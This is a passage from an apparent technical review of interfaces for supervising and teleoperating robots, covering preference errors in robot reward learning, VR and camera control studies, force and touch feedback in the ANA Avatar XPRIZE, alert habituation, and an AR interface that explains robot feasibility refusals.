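Random slips and a real display effect would also affect the robot differently. Slips push the reward model's predictions towards 50 per cent, which weakens what it learns without favouring a particular kind of route. If a display makes people favour wide detours, however, collecting more answers with it would only teach the robot to take detours more reliably. *TREND* (2025), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, simulates random slips by reversing 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the answers about robot-arm tasks. The 19 per cent error rate in the calculation above is close to the lowest of these rates.

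### When a preference counts as an error

Feedback displays can also differ in how many recordings people compare at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts taught a simulated one-legged robot to move forward by comparing recordings in either pairs or larger groups. Errors made up 10.8 per cent of their preferences with groups and 12.8 per cent with pairs. Groups also led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions. If both methods were equally likely to produce the better policy, groups would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17 per cent of the time, so this result is promising but weak evidence.

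To calculate an error rate for human preferences, researchers need a standard for correct answers, and they often use the reward built into the simulator. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared this reward with two sets of human preferences about a robot hand handling a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60 per cent of cases in one set and 55 per cent in the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time, so people may have been judging something the reward didn't measure.

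In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring movement in some pairs, even though the interface displayed the scores. They did this because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. A person who disagrees with the simulator's reward therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Correcting what the robot failed to see

Mistakes are easier to define when people correct a robot's perception, for example by adding a hammer that is on the table but missing from the robot's model of the scene. *Happily Error After* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023) compared VR with a screen for this task. The 56 participants used both to help a robot arm that had three toys in front of it: a hammer, a screwdriver and a banana. In every trial, the researchers made the robot miss one of the toys.

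Participants compared a live camera picture with the robot's virtual table, chose the missing toy from a menu and put it in the right place. They then watched a virtual arm rehearse picking it up before sending the movement to the real arm.

Most participants found VR easier and more useful than the screen, and would rather use it again. Participants were slower in VR at first, averaging 81 seconds to add the missing toy in the practice trial, compared with 35 seconds on the screen. They then got faster in VR but showed no significant improvement on the screen. This may be partly because the slow start in VR left more room to improve.

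VR had no significant effect on how accurately people placed the toy, though one participant wrote that "VR had more accurate object placement". The measurement was rough because it compared the centre of the virtual toy with the centre of a box the software drew round the real one. People made fewer repeated attempts to add the missing toy in VR than on the screen. In *Comparing a 2D Keyboard and Mouse Interface to Virtual Reality*, LeMasurier, Tukpah and colleagues (2024) also found mixed results. People directing a robot performed better with a keyboard and mouse but had fewer collisions in VR.

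Wozniak and colleagues hid one toy in every trial, so participants only had to work out which one was missing, whereas a supervisor watching a working robot doesn't know whether anything is missing. Many participants also moved toys that the robot had already detected, perhaps because the virtual toys didn't look exactly like the real ones. Including some trials with no missing toy would show how often people make unnecessary corrections, as well as how often they notice a real error.

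## Controlling the camera while inspecting a maze through a walking robot

Someone who inspects a building through a mobile robot has to steer the robot, aim its camera and notice what the picture shows. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (Zaman, ElSayed et al., 2026) compared ways of controlling the robot and its camera. Seventeen people in VR headsets guided a four-legged robot through a real maze with foam walls. They had to photograph every circle on the walls, ignore the triangles, finish quickly and keep the robot from touching anything.

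### Two ways to move and two ways to look

Participants steered the robot with thumbsticks or by walking on an omnidirectional treadmill, whose floor moves to keep the walker near the centre. The treadmill system used the participant's walking to set the robot's speed rather than making the robot match each step. The robot's top speed was 0.5 metres a second with both methods.

The robot carried two stereo cameras, each of which recorded a separate picture for each eye. A fixed camera on its head faced the same way as its body, which helped participants steer and judge the gap to a wall. A steerable camera above its back could be turned sideways to show a symbol while the robot walked forwards, or down to show the width of the robot's body. Participants aimed it with a thumbstick or by turning their heads. The headset showed one camera's view at a time, and participants switched between them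 with a button.

Combining the two ways of moving with the two ways of looking gives four interfaces. Each participant did three runs with each interface, and the order of the interfaces varied, for 204 runs in total. The all-joystick interface was at a disadvantage because the same thumbsticks controlled both the robot and the camera. Participants had to press another button to switch between them, so they couldn't steer and turn the camera at the same time.

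### From the camera to the headset

A computer on the robot's back captured 15 stereo frames a second, shrank and compressed them, and sent them over Wi-Fi to the headset. Between frames, the robot could move about 3.3 centimetres at top speed, or turn almost 6 degrees at its maximum rate of 1.5 radians a second. Shrinking and compressing the frames removed some of the fine detail that helps people judge depth.

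In the other direction, the software sent movement and camera commands 20 times a second. A robot command and its acknowledgement typically took 9 milliseconds, and a camera command took 15 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time the camera motors needed to turn and the time the new picture took to reach the person's eyes. Zaman and colleagues did not measure the full delay between a command and the new picture.

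The robot always followed the latest command instead of working through a queue, so someone who released the thumbstick didn't have to wait for old movements to finish. A supervisor may have to wait for them with a robot that executes action chunks.

### What head control improved

The table gives averages per run, adjusted for the maze, the number of symbols and practice.

| | Joystick movement, joystick camera | Joystick movement, head camera | Treadmill, joystick camera | Treadmill, head camera |
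|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 258 s | 178 s | 282 s | 214 s |
| Wall contacts | 6.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Total time touching walls | 19.5 s | 11.6 s | 23.9 s | 14.2 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Presence (1 to 10) | 5.5 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 59 | 77 | 69 | 77 |
| Sickness symptoms (0 to 3) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Circles photographed | 99.3% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

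Joystick movement with a head-guided camera was significantly faster than every other combination and led to significantly fewer wall contacts. Part of its advantage over the all-joystick interface may come from not needing the extra button. People who walked on the treadmill didn't need that button either, because they had a thumbstick free for the camera. Head control still saved them 68 seconds, or 24 per cent, so the button can't explain the whole gain in speed.

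The evidence on wall contact is less clear. On the treadmill, head control barely changed the number of contacts. It reduced total contact time by 41 per cent with either way of moving, but the statistical model assumed the same proportional effect for both, so these aren't two independent findings. Contact also had little consequence because the walls were soft and the speed limit was low, and people might drive more carefully beside a brick wall.

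The camera affected completion time so much partly because walking took up little of that time. The maze was 9 metres long, and the robot could cover that distance in 18 seconds at top speed. Even allowing for detours, participants must have spent most of each run looking, turning and taking photographs.

### Comfort, presence and performance

Presence, the feeling of being in the remote place, was highest with the treadmill and head-guided camera, which Zaman and colleagues call the strongest compromise on experience. The scores give this description only limited support. Compared with joystick movement and the head-guided camera, the treadmill combination had slightly but not significantly higher presence, equal usability, and significantly higher workload. Eight of the 17 participants ranked joystick movement with the head-guided camera first.

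Walking had a stronger effect on people's impressions when they aimed the camera by thumbstick. Compared with the all-joystick interface, the treadmill raised presence by about one point and usability by ten, but it also increased workload. People were neither faster nor significantly better at avoiding walls. A designer who measured only presence and usability would have chosen the treadmill even though it did not improve performance.

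Sickness scores were low with all four interfaces. Averaged over 11 symptoms, a score of 0.16 equals fewer than two symptoms at the mildest level. However, Zaman and colleagues had excluded anyone who said they were prone to motion sickness or discomfort in VR. Seven participants still reported some fatigue or discomfort after a session of about three and a half hours, so the study provides little evidence that people could wear the headset comfortably for a working day.

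### What people did with the two cameras

Participants switched views about six or seven times per run when they steered the camera with a thumbstick, but fewer than two times when they steered it with their heads. They also spent 83 to 85 per cent of the run in the steerable view with head control, compared with 63 to 65 per cent with the thumbstick. They used both cameras in 75 of the 102 thumbstick runs but in only 34 of the 102 head-control runs.

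Each switch between views takes time because the person has to work out again how the picture relates to the robot's body. Turning the head to the left and back is easier to track. This may be why participants who used head control could stay in one view. Those using only joysticks relied increasingly on the fixed camera, and their share of time in the steerable view fell from 71 per cent in the first fifth of the maze to 55 per cent in the last.

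Zaman and colleagues then tested whether these habits could account for the differences in performance. When they added the camera data to their models, the test statistic for differences between interfaces fell by 32 per cent for completion time, 29 per cent for the number of contacts and 58 per cent for contact time. These reductions don't measure how much switching contributed to the delays or contacts, because people might also switch in response to a contact, for example to find out from the fixed camera how to free a robot caught against a wall. Zaman and colleagues therefore treat the analysis as exploratory.

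People who stayed in the steerable view late in the maze had fewer wall contacts but took longer, even after the analysis controlled for which interface they used. The experiment didn't test showing both views together, which might avoid some switching but would shrink the main picture or require transmitting more video.

### Why the photographs say little about missed findings

Participants photographed nearly every circle with every interface. They had 306 circles to find over 51 runs with each interface, and the estimated rates correspond to about one to four misses. With so few misses, the study can't show whether one way of controlling the camera helps people notice more.

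Inspectors looking for cracks or leaks often don't know what a fault will look like, whereas Zaman and colleagues' participants searched for distinctive circles and had no time limit. The completion score also left out photographs of triangles, so false alarms didn't lower it. Fainter marks and a time limit would make the task harder. Mixing marks that indicate damage with harmless ones, and scoring both misses and false alarms, would then show whether participants who finished sooner had also looked less carefully.

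### Keyboard and mouse, or virtual reality

Instead of driving a robot continuously, an operator can direct it through human-in-the-loop planning. The operator sets a goal or a few waypoints, looks at the path that the software proposes, and approves or changes it. LeMasurier and colleagues compared a VR interface for this kind of planning with a keyboard-and-mouse interface modelled on those from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots. Participants had fewer collisions in VR but performed better in both navigation and manipulation with the keyboard and mouse.

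They recommend keyboard and mouse for low-risk work and VR where a collision could do serious harm. The choice also depends on the size of each effect. If VR adds *t* minutes to a job and prevents *c* collisions per job on average, it is worth using when a collision sets work back by more than *t*/*c* minutes. If VR adds two minutes per job and prevents one collision every ten jobs, the threshold is 20 minutes. Knocking over an empty box would cause a shorter delay than that, and breaking a gripper a much longer one.

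In an older experiment, *Comparing Robot Grasping Teleoperation*, 18 people stacked cups with a remote arm. An interface that let them choose their viewpoint in VR and move the gripper with a hand controller cut completion time by 101 seconds, or 66 per cent. The difference in results may come from how much the operator has to control. Moving a gripper in three dimensions with a mouse is awkward, but if a planner works out the movement, the operator mainly has to choose a goal and check the path, and a mouse works well for that.

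The planning software may also account for some of the safety that people attribute to VR. *Improving Usability, Efficiency, and Safety of UAV Path Planning* (2019) compared VR, a touchscreen and manual control for flying a drone. Planning took an average of 68 seconds in VR and 129 on the touchscreen. Both planning interfaces led to significantly fewer crashes than manual control, and the paper attributes this to software that handled safety separately from the user's route. If an experiment compared VR planning only with manual flying, the headset would appear to provide a safety benefit that a touchscreen can also provide.

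### What each viewpoint hides

An egocentric view from the robot shows surfaces in front of it in detail, but nearby objects hide whatever is behind them. Suppose a camera at height *h* looks over a box of height *b* whose far top edge is a distance *d* away. The box hides a strip of floor behind it with length

*s* = *db*/(*h* − *b*)

A camera 0.6 metres above the ground can't see the first 2 metres of ground behind a box that is 0.3 metres high and 2 metres away. Raising the camera to 2.4 metres shortens this hidden strip to about 29 centimetres. Turning the camera on a low robot doesn't remove the strip, because the camera stays at the same height.

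An exocentric view from above would show the maze's corridors and the robot's distance from the walls on both sides, but it would not help an operator find the circles, because they were on vertical surfaces. In a furnished room, it would also miss anything under a table. A side view shows height, but one object can block another, so no single outside camera suits every inspection task.

A reconstructed 3D scene lets the person look from almost any position, including places where there is no camera. The view can mislead if the software fills unseen areas with smooth surfaces or shows an old scan as though it were current. For example, the person may walk round a virtual box and see a clear floor that no sensor has recorded. Colouring surfaces by how recently the robot observed them, and leaving unobserved areas blank, would make missing or outdated data easier to notice.

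The scene can also lack an object that the robot failed to recognise, like the missing toys. *What you see is (not) what you get* (2023) describes a system whose users can add such an object by hand and can also move a second camera. Supervisors need a live picture beside the reconstruction to check the robot's perception, because if they see only the robot's model, they can't see what the robot missed.

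Zaman and colleagues had a virtual copy of their maze that tracked the real robot by motion capture and recorded wall contacts. Participants steered using the live cameras rather than this copy. The copy would have let them choose any viewpoint, but it would not have shown an unmodelled chair in a corridor before the robot walked into it.

### When the person watches instead of driving

All participants in the maze experiment chose the robot's movements themselves, so when they pushed the thumbstick left and the picture swung left, they knew why. Someone watching an autonomous robot turn left has to work out why it turned before deciding whether it should have.

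A simple model shows how much this uncertainty could matter. Suppose a robot strays 10 degrees from its proper course, and its normal gait makes its heading vary with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A driver who knows the commanded course has a sensitivity of *d*′ = 10/5 = 2. A watcher's guess about the proper course might have its own standard deviation of 10 degrees, which gives

*d*′ = 10/√(5² + 10²) ≈ 0.9

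With no bias towards either answer, the driver would detect about 84 per cent of such errors and the watcher about 67 per cent. The watcher would also raise about twice as many false alarms. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why showing the agent's planned course could help a watcher more than a sharper picture would. However, if the agent plans to skip a corridor and follows that plan, only someone who knows the inspection task will notice the error.

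People who only watch the robot have their hands free, so a camera joystick no longer competes with steering, and head control may save them less time than it saved the drivers. They can also look away from the route. But they can't anticipate the robot's turns, which could make a moving picture harder to follow and perhaps more nauseating. If the robot's policy uses the same camera, turning the camera to inspect a wall could also change what the robot does, so a supervisor needs a separate camera, or at least one whose movements don't alter the policy's input.

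In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people with different levels of experience watched a robot explore autonomously and decided when to step in. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. Experts gave it more time and intervened when they saw it fail or work inefficiently. Many participants also looked for walls, narrow passages and dead ends, and at least one gave the robot a certain amount of time to solve the problem itself. These cues help an operator notice when a robot is stuck in a maze, but they would be little help when a robot walks smoothly past a corridor it should have inspected, or when an arm reaches without hesitation for the full cup.

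*Mirror Eyes* (2025) measured how quickly 33 people told a robot to stop when they saw it making a mistake. One display gave the robot animated eyes, and the other added a reflection of what the robot was attending to. With the reflection, people stopped errors in the first step of a task after 4.7 seconds on average instead of 5.5, and errors in the second step after 14.6 seconds instead of 15.8.

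Some of the improvement may come from a false alarm that happened to count as a success, rather than from better detection. One person with the reflection stopped a second-step error after 4.3 seconds, while the earliest stop for such an error without the reflection came after 14.1 seconds. If the average covers 33 people, this one value would lower it by about a third of a second.

The baseline display in that experiment showed where the robot was looking, and the maze experiment showed that camera control affects drivers. Researchers could combine the two questions by having a policy guide the robot through the maze and planting faults, such as a skipped corridor or a photograph of a triangle. Watchers could use a head-guided, joystick-controlled or automatically aimed camera, with and without the planned route shown. Recorded video from the drivers' runs wouldn't be enough, because watchers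 must be able to look where the driver didn't.

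## Force, touch and sound in the ANA Avatar XPRIZE

Anyone who lifts a lidded cup can tell from its weight whether it is full, but a supervisor can't see this through a camera. A robot can measure the weight and convey it to the operator as a push on the arm, a vibration, a sound or a number. The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a four-year competition with $10 million in prizes, tested robots that did this. Jury members operated each team's robot from another room after less than an hour of training.

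Touch was the weakest part of most systems at the semifinals. Behnke, Adams and Locke (2023) report in *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* that the 20 best teams earned 54 per cent of the available points for touch and force feedback, the lowest share for any question about the operator's experience. The same teams earned 77 per cent for seeing and hearing clearly.

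### The final's ten tasks

Seventeen teams reached the final in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. The course imitated a mission on another planet. The operator drove the robot to a desk, introduced themselves to a "mission commander" and repeated back the instructions. They then threw a switch, crossed the arena, picked out a full canister among empty ones by its weight, and put it in a slot. After steering through a narrow passage, they unscrewed a bolt with a power drill and reached through a barrier for a rough rock among smooth ones.

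Operators had 25 minutes to do the tasks in order, and a failed task ended the run. Each completed task earned one point. The operator could award up to three more for feeling present, seeing and hearing the commander clearly, and finding the system easy to use. The commander could award up to two for how present and understandable the operator seemed. Each team kept the better score from its two runs, and time broke ties.

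NimbRo, a team from the University of Bonn, won with all 15 points in 5 minutes 50 seconds. Pollen Robotics also scored 15 but took 10 minutes 50 seconds. Northeastern and AVATRINA were the only other teams to complete the course. The table counts runs at the four handling tasks. It uses times that Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues took from the broadcast for *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023).

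| Task | Runs that reached it | Runs that completed it | NimbRo's times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the full canister by weight | 23 | 19 | 22 s and 26 s |
| Put it in the slot | 19 | 17 | 6 s and 9 s |
| Unscrew the bolt with the drill | 15 | 10 | 116 s and 64 s |
| Retrieve the rough rock | 10 | 6 | 66 s and 62 s |

Runs that ended at the rock task may have failed for lack of time rather than because the operator couldn't feel the rocks. Three of the four unsuccessful runs reached the task with less than six minutes left, and Northeastern's successful operator needed more than nine minutes.

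Accounts also differ on whether operators had to find the rock by touch alone. Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* that the scoring rule required operators to feel the texture without seeing it, and that a black curtain blocked the view of Northeastern's operator. Lenz and colleagues write that NimbRo's operator could see the stones and had to judge whether touch distinguished them. NimbRo's success is therefore weaker evidence than Northeastern's that operators can work without sight.

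### What NimbRo's operator saw, felt and heard

NimbRo's operator sat in a chair with each hand in a glove fixed to a robot arm, and steered the remote robot with their feet. A headset showed the view from two cameras on the remote robot's head, which copied the operator's head movements about 200 milliseconds late. To hide this delay, the software projected each camera image onto the inside of a virtual sphere, so the view turned as soon as the operator's head did.

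When the robot's arm touched something, a sensor in its wrist measured the force, and the arm holding the operator's glove pushed back. The gloves had brakes that stopped a finger from closing further when the matching robot finger met resistance. When a robot fingertip touched an object, it triggered a 200-millisecond vibration. On the left index finger, a small motor replaced the brake and could pull the finger open, so the operator could feel a contact without moving that finger.

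To tell rough rocks from smooth ones, two microphones picked up vibrations in the robot's left index finger and the air around it. A neural network classified sections of the signal, each about 10 milliseconds long, as rough or smooth. Rough surfaces produced a strong vibration at 60 hertz in the operator's glove, and smooth ones a weak vibration at 120 hertz. The operator could also hear the finger scratching the stone.

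A stereo microphone on the robot's moving head picked up speech and room sound, so the direction of a sound changed as the operator turned. The system sent the audio over two Wi-Fi bands at once to guard against lost data. A screen on the robot's head showed an animated picture of the operator's face, reconstructed from cameras on the headset. The face helped people near the robot talk to the operator. On a robot that sometimes runs a policy, the face would have to disappear when the policy took over, or bystanders might think a person was still in control.

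### Which parts made the difference

Lenz and colleagues say the system's robustness was a major reason for their success. The software could restart an arm or a failed program during a run, and the team added an automatic check whenever an undetected fault spoiled a test. They also credit frequent tests under competition conditions, a rehearsed training plan, the close match between the operator's movements and the robot's, and the moving head. After a safe first run of 8 minutes 15 seconds, the team raised the robot's top speed and told the second operator to take more risks, which contributed to the winning time.

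Their paper tests the effect of removing the moving head, but not any of the other channels. With full head movement, all seven attempts at a task succeeded, taking 71 seconds on average. The average rose to 112 seconds with rotation only and 158 seconds with a fixed view, where one attempt failed. The times varied widely and the groups were small. A later study with 35 people compared levels of training, but everyone used the complete system. Neither experiment measured how much slower or clumsier an operator would be without force, touch or sound.

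The canister task doesn't show this either. NimbRo's headset displayed the object's estimated weight on a virtual wristwatch, so the operator could have found the full canister by reading the number.

Hauser and colleagues compared technologies across 16 teams. Teams with force feedback on the operator's arm completed about three more tasks than teams without it. But they also received better ratings for picture and sound quality, which force feedback doesn't improve, so Hauser and colleagues suspect that force feedback was a sign of a well-prepared team.

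Chance is another possible explanation. The analysis made 200 comparisons, relating eight technologies to two scores and 23 survey questions. At the chosen threshold of *p* < 0.1, about 20 would appear significant even if none of the technologies mattered, and the paper reports 18. Eleven of the 18 involve force feedback, but the ratings are correlated, so a few strong teams could have produced all 11.

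Teams could complete the course without force feedback on the arm. AVATRINA did so using vibration and a graphic that showed the load. Pollen Robotics came second with consumer VR controllers that vibrated and a device that applied force only at the elbow.

### How force travels in both directions

Engineers use the term bilateral teleoperation for a link that sends movement one way and force the other. In NimbRo's system, it works as follows:

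1. A sensor beside the glove measures how the operator's hand pushes, and the arm holding the glove moves with the hand so that it feels weightless.
2. The system sends the hand's position and orientation to the robot, whose arm moves to match.
3. The sensor in the robot's wrist measures the force of any contact.
4. That measurement travels back, and the arm at the operator's end applies a corresponding force to the hand.

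The controllers repeat this cycle 1,000 times a second. If the delay is very short, pressing the robot's hand on a table feels much like pressing on a table.

With a longer delay, the operator feels nothing when the robot first touches the table and so keeps pushing. The returned force then arrives suddenly and throws the operator's hand back. The robot's hand follows and leaves the table, but the force from the earlier contact is still arriving and pushes the operator's hand farther away. When the operator tries again, the robot may hit the table harder. It can end up hammering on the table when the operator only wanted to rest its hand there.

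A simplified calculation shows where the extra energy comes from. Suppose the operator's hand has moved a distance *x* beyond the point of contact, at a velocity *v*, and the table returns a force of *k* newtons per metre. Without delay, the force on the hand is −*kx*. With a round-trip delay *T*, it depends on where the hand was *T* seconds ago, which for a short delay is about *x* − *Tv*:

*F* ≈ −*k*(*x* − *Tv*) = −*kx* + *kTv*

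The term *kTv* pushes the hand in the direction it is already moving, so it adds energy. Friction in the device and the resistance of the operator's arm remove energy with a force of −*bv*, where *b* measures the damping. The contact settles down only if the damping is larger:

*b* > *kT*

If *b* is 20 newton-seconds per metre and pressing one centimetre into the table should return 10 newtons (*k* = 1,000), the delay must stay below about 20 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, *k* can't be much more than 100, so the same press returns about 1 newton and the hard table feels soft. Designers can add damping instead, but then the operator's hand feels as if it is moving through syrup.

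*Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Manipulators* (Hejrati, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2025) shows this trade-off in a hydraulic arm of the kind used in mining and forestry. The operator wore an exoskeleton that returned forces to their own arm. The researchers kept the machine stable despite a constant delay of 150 milliseconds by making the controller respond less strongly. In tests where the machine was meant to press 800 times as hard as the operator, the typical force error rose from 392 newtons without the delay to 677 with it, and the typical position error rose from 2.7 to 10 centimetres. A stable machine can therefore still be too inaccurate for work near people or fragile objects.

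Published delays are hard to compare because companies may measure different parts of the cycle between an operator's movement and the feedback from the robot. In November 2026, Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, claimed a minimum delay of 80 milliseconds for a system in which humanoid robots copy a person's movements. UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* reports that Unitree didn't disclose how it calculated its performance figures. A delay of 80 milliseconds would put the robot 8 centimetres behind a hand moving at one metre a second. If the figure excludes the time it takes for the picture or force to reach the operator, the operator has to wait longer than 80 milliseconds to notice the error.

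### Vibration, sound and forbidden regions

A vibration can signal contact without pushing the hand, so a late one doesn't cause the oscillation described above. But an operator who feels a contact 200 milliseconds late may already have crushed a paper cup. A simple vibration also doesn't stop the hand or show the direction of the force.

Sound has the same advantage and needs little equipment. Northeastern's glove couldn't reproduce the fine vibration of a finger scraping a rock, so the team put a microphone near the robot's hand. The operator moved the hand over the rocks, listened for scratching and chose correctly. The sound helped partly because she knew how she was moving the hand. Someone watching a policy explore the same rocks would hear the scratching but might not know which finger caused it.

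Another approach is to calculate forces at the operator's end from a model of the scene, which avoids waiting for the robot. AVATRINA used a depth camera to build a relief map of the rock, so the operator could feel its texture with a virtual stylus before the robot touched it. Similar calculations can produce virtual fixtures, which resist movement into a forbidden region or guide the hand along a path. For a round region of radius *r* around the full cup, the resisting force could be

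*F* = *k*(*r* − *d*) when *d* < *r*, and zero otherwise,

where *d* is the gripper's distance from the cup. With *k* = 500 newtons per metre and a radius of 8 centimetres, a gripper 6 centimetres from the cup would meet a force of 10 newtons.

NimbRo used this kind of resistance to protect the robot's joints. To make up for a delay of up to 200 milliseconds, software predicted where the robot's arm was about to be and pushed the operator's hand back before a joint reached its limit. If the operator pushed through the resistance, the arm stopped and then restarted safely.

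For a robot that runs a policy, software could apply the same region to the policy's commands and stop the arm at the boundary. This would give the supervisor at the table much more than two seconds, but only if the software had correctly identified the full cup. If somebody moved that cup after the last update, the region would cover an empty patch of table. The supervisor would also need a way to remove the region when the robot had to move the full cup.

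### Feeling present and doing the job

Hejrati and colleagues also asked ten people to grasp an object with the hydraulic arm, once with a VR headset and once with a monitor. Participants then rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Several concerned embodiment, the feeling that the machine is an extension of one's own body. Embodiment includes self-location, the feeling of being where the machine is.

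| | VR headset | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Felt located where the machine was | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Felt they saw through the machine's eyes | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Felt they looked round by moving their head | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Felt they controlled the arm like their own | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Felt confident | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Found the task mentally demanding | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Time to complete the task | 25 s | 45 s |

People felt more embodied with the headset and finished in little more than half the time, but neither effect necessarily caused the other. Only the headset let people turn the robot's camera by moving their heads. Seeing the object from a better angle could have made people faster and, separately, made them feel present. Testing a monitor with a head-controlled camera would help distinguish these explanations. The exoskeleton returned forces in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure the value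 of touch, which Hejrati and colleagues leave to a future study.

Elsewhere, embodiment and performance don't always go together. In the maze experiment, walking on a treadmill increased presence without making people faster. In the XPRIZE final, headset use was not significantly associated with task scores, and Northeastern came third using a large screen. Hauser and colleagues cite a study in which people reported feeling touch through a remote limb, although the equipment gave them only a picture. Feeling a touch is therefore poor evidence that the robot transmitted any information about the contact.

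Feeling embodied in a robot can even cause mistakes. Some of NimbRo's seated participants misjudged the gap between the robot and a table because they expected their own legs to hit the table, although the robot had no legs. Someone responsible for stopping a machine has to know its shape, and a strong feeling that the machine's body is their own may make that harder.

### When a policy moves the robot

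A supervisor who isn't driving the robot has to know whether a push on the hand means the robot touched something, is unsure what to do, or is about to move.

Contact signals are the easiest to interpret. A vibration when the gripper closes on the full cup comes too late to prevent the grasp, but the supervisor can still stop the robot before it carries the cup away. A force signal could help more once the robot starts to lift, since 250 millilitres of coffee adds about 2.5 newtons to the load. A supervisor who expects an empty cup can detect the error from the extra weight, even when a lid hides the coffee. Software could make the same comparison and sound an alert if it had the expected weight of an empty cup.

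An interface could also make a handle vibrate more strongly when the policy is uncertain, for example when repeated predictions lead to different cups. This might warn the supervisor before the arm reaches for one. But if the policy were confident and wrong, the handle would not vibrate as the arm reached for the full cup, which might reassure a supervisor who was about to intervene.

Haptic shared control conveys the intended motion through a handle that both the person and the software can move. If the policy's target position for the handle is *x*ₚ and the person holds it at *x*ₕ, the handle can apply a force of *K*(*x*ₚ − *x*ₕ). With *K* = 100 newtons per metre, a 5-centimetre gap produces a pull of 5 newtons. The supervisor would feel the handle pulling towards the full cup and could resist, which is quicker than finding a stop button. Designers must decide separately how the robot should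 combine the two commands.

A weak pull is easy to miss, and a strong one tires the supervisor's arm or drags it along. A supervisor who relaxes and lets the handle lead will feel very little force, because the disagreement stays close to zero. They would have to notice from the movement alone that the robot was going to the wrong cup. Holding a handle throughout a shift also makes it difficult to watch several robots.

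### Alerts that people learn to ignore

The best argument for sound and vibration is that they can reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. If a supervisor glances at another screen for three seconds, the robot can diverge from its path and grasp the full cup unseen. An alert half a second after the divergence would give the supervisor a second and a half to look back and press stop.

Extra signals also take up attention. Hauser and colleagues report that judges found it very hard to talk with the support team while operating a robot, which is a reason to keep spoken alerts short. NimbRo hid its status indicators when everything was working and showed a rear view only when the operator reversed or looked up. Lenz and colleagues attribute part of the operators' feeling of presence to such unobtrusive graphics, but didn't compare them with busier ones. A supervisor may need more reminders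 than an operator, because driving the robot keeps the operator's attention on it.

Habituation, the gradual loss of response to a repeated signal, is a particular danger when errors are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 reaches a day and 10 are wrong. An alert that catches 90 per cent of the errors but also sounds on 5 per cent of the correct reaches would produce 9 real warnings and about 50 false ones. The supervisor would learn that most alerts are false. With a stricter threshold, the alert might catch only 6 errors but raise 5 false alarms. More than half of the alerts would then be real, but four errors a day would trigger no alert.

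The better setting depends on how people respond, so an experiment has to test the supervisor as well as the detector. *Mirror Eyes* timed how quickly people stopped a robot's mistakes with different visual displays, and researchers could do the same for sound, vibration and a shared handle. Some of the planted errors should trigger no alert. If people with alerts miss more of these than people without them, they are relying on the alerts instead of watching. The errors should also be rare and the sessions several hours long, because people may stop noticing a vibration that works well for the first ten minutes.

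## Telling an agent which object or place is meant

A supervisor who stops the arm on its way to the full cup still has to tell the robot which cup to take instead. This is spatial reference, which means picking out an object, place or direction by word, gesture, gaze or mark so that the agent selects the same one. *Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) describes an AR interface, X-OOHRI, in which people give instructions by moving life-size virtual copies of the objects around them. If the robot can't do what they ask, the copy turns red and a label gives the reason.

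### From a real object to a command

The user wears a Quest 3 passthrough headset. Before the session, the headset's pictures go to GPT-5.1, used here as a vision-language model. For each object, the model fills in a record of its size, weight, position and the actions that make sense for it. A mug, for example, can be moved, filled or stacked. The model fills in a similar record for each robot from its data sheet, including how much the robot can lift and how wide its gripper opens. Wang and colleagues modelled the shapes of the virtual copies by hand because the automatic methods they tried weren't good enough.

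When the user points a controller at an object, a white circle appears if the software has stored any actions for it. A menu then lists these actions, with currently impossible ones in grey. The default action is "Move", in which the user drags a virtual copy of the object to where the real one should go. The software checks whether the object is within the robot's reach, fits in its gripper, and is light enough for it to carry. While the user drags the copy, the software also checks whether the robot can reach the new place. If a check fails, the copy turns red and a label gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach".

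The user has several ways to resolve a refusal:

| Resolution | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | The robot moves other objects first | It pulls out a basket, puts foam blocks in it and pushes it back |
| Alternative | The software suggests a similar object or another place | It offers a bottle on a lower shelf |
| Ignore | Nothing; the robot tries anyway | The user thinks the refusal is mistaken |
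| Extra instruction | The user adds a preparatory step | The user first moves a carton that blocks a book |
| Physical help | The user does part of the job | The user opens a door for a robot vacuum cleaner |

With the first two options, the interface previews the result. The robot receives its commands only after the user confirms.

A refusal can be wrong if the records it is based on are wrong. GPT-5.1 assigned 98.7 per cent of categories correctly in a test on 20 objects, but it could misjudge properties that a picture doesn't show, such as the weight of an opaque bottle. It would have the same trouble with a lidded cup of coffee. If it overestimates the weight, the user sees a mistaken refusal with a convincing reason, but can choose "Ignore". If it underestimates the weight, the copy keeps its normal colour and the user learns of the mistake only when the robot fails.

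Misplaced copies can also cause errors. Before the user recalibrated the headset, which took about 13 seconds, the copies were out of position by an average of 7.5 centimetres, enough for one cup to be mistaken for another 10 centimetres away.

### What the study of X-OOHRI tested

Fourteen people aged 18 to 25 used the interface to move a blocked book, put a bottle under a soda machine and fill it, and have an aisle vacuumed. All of them finished, averaging 114 seconds on each part of a task. All agreed that the interface helped them understand what the robots could and couldn't do, and 13 agreed that it helped them understand when to assist. They rated its usability at 79 out of 100, although four needed extra technical support.

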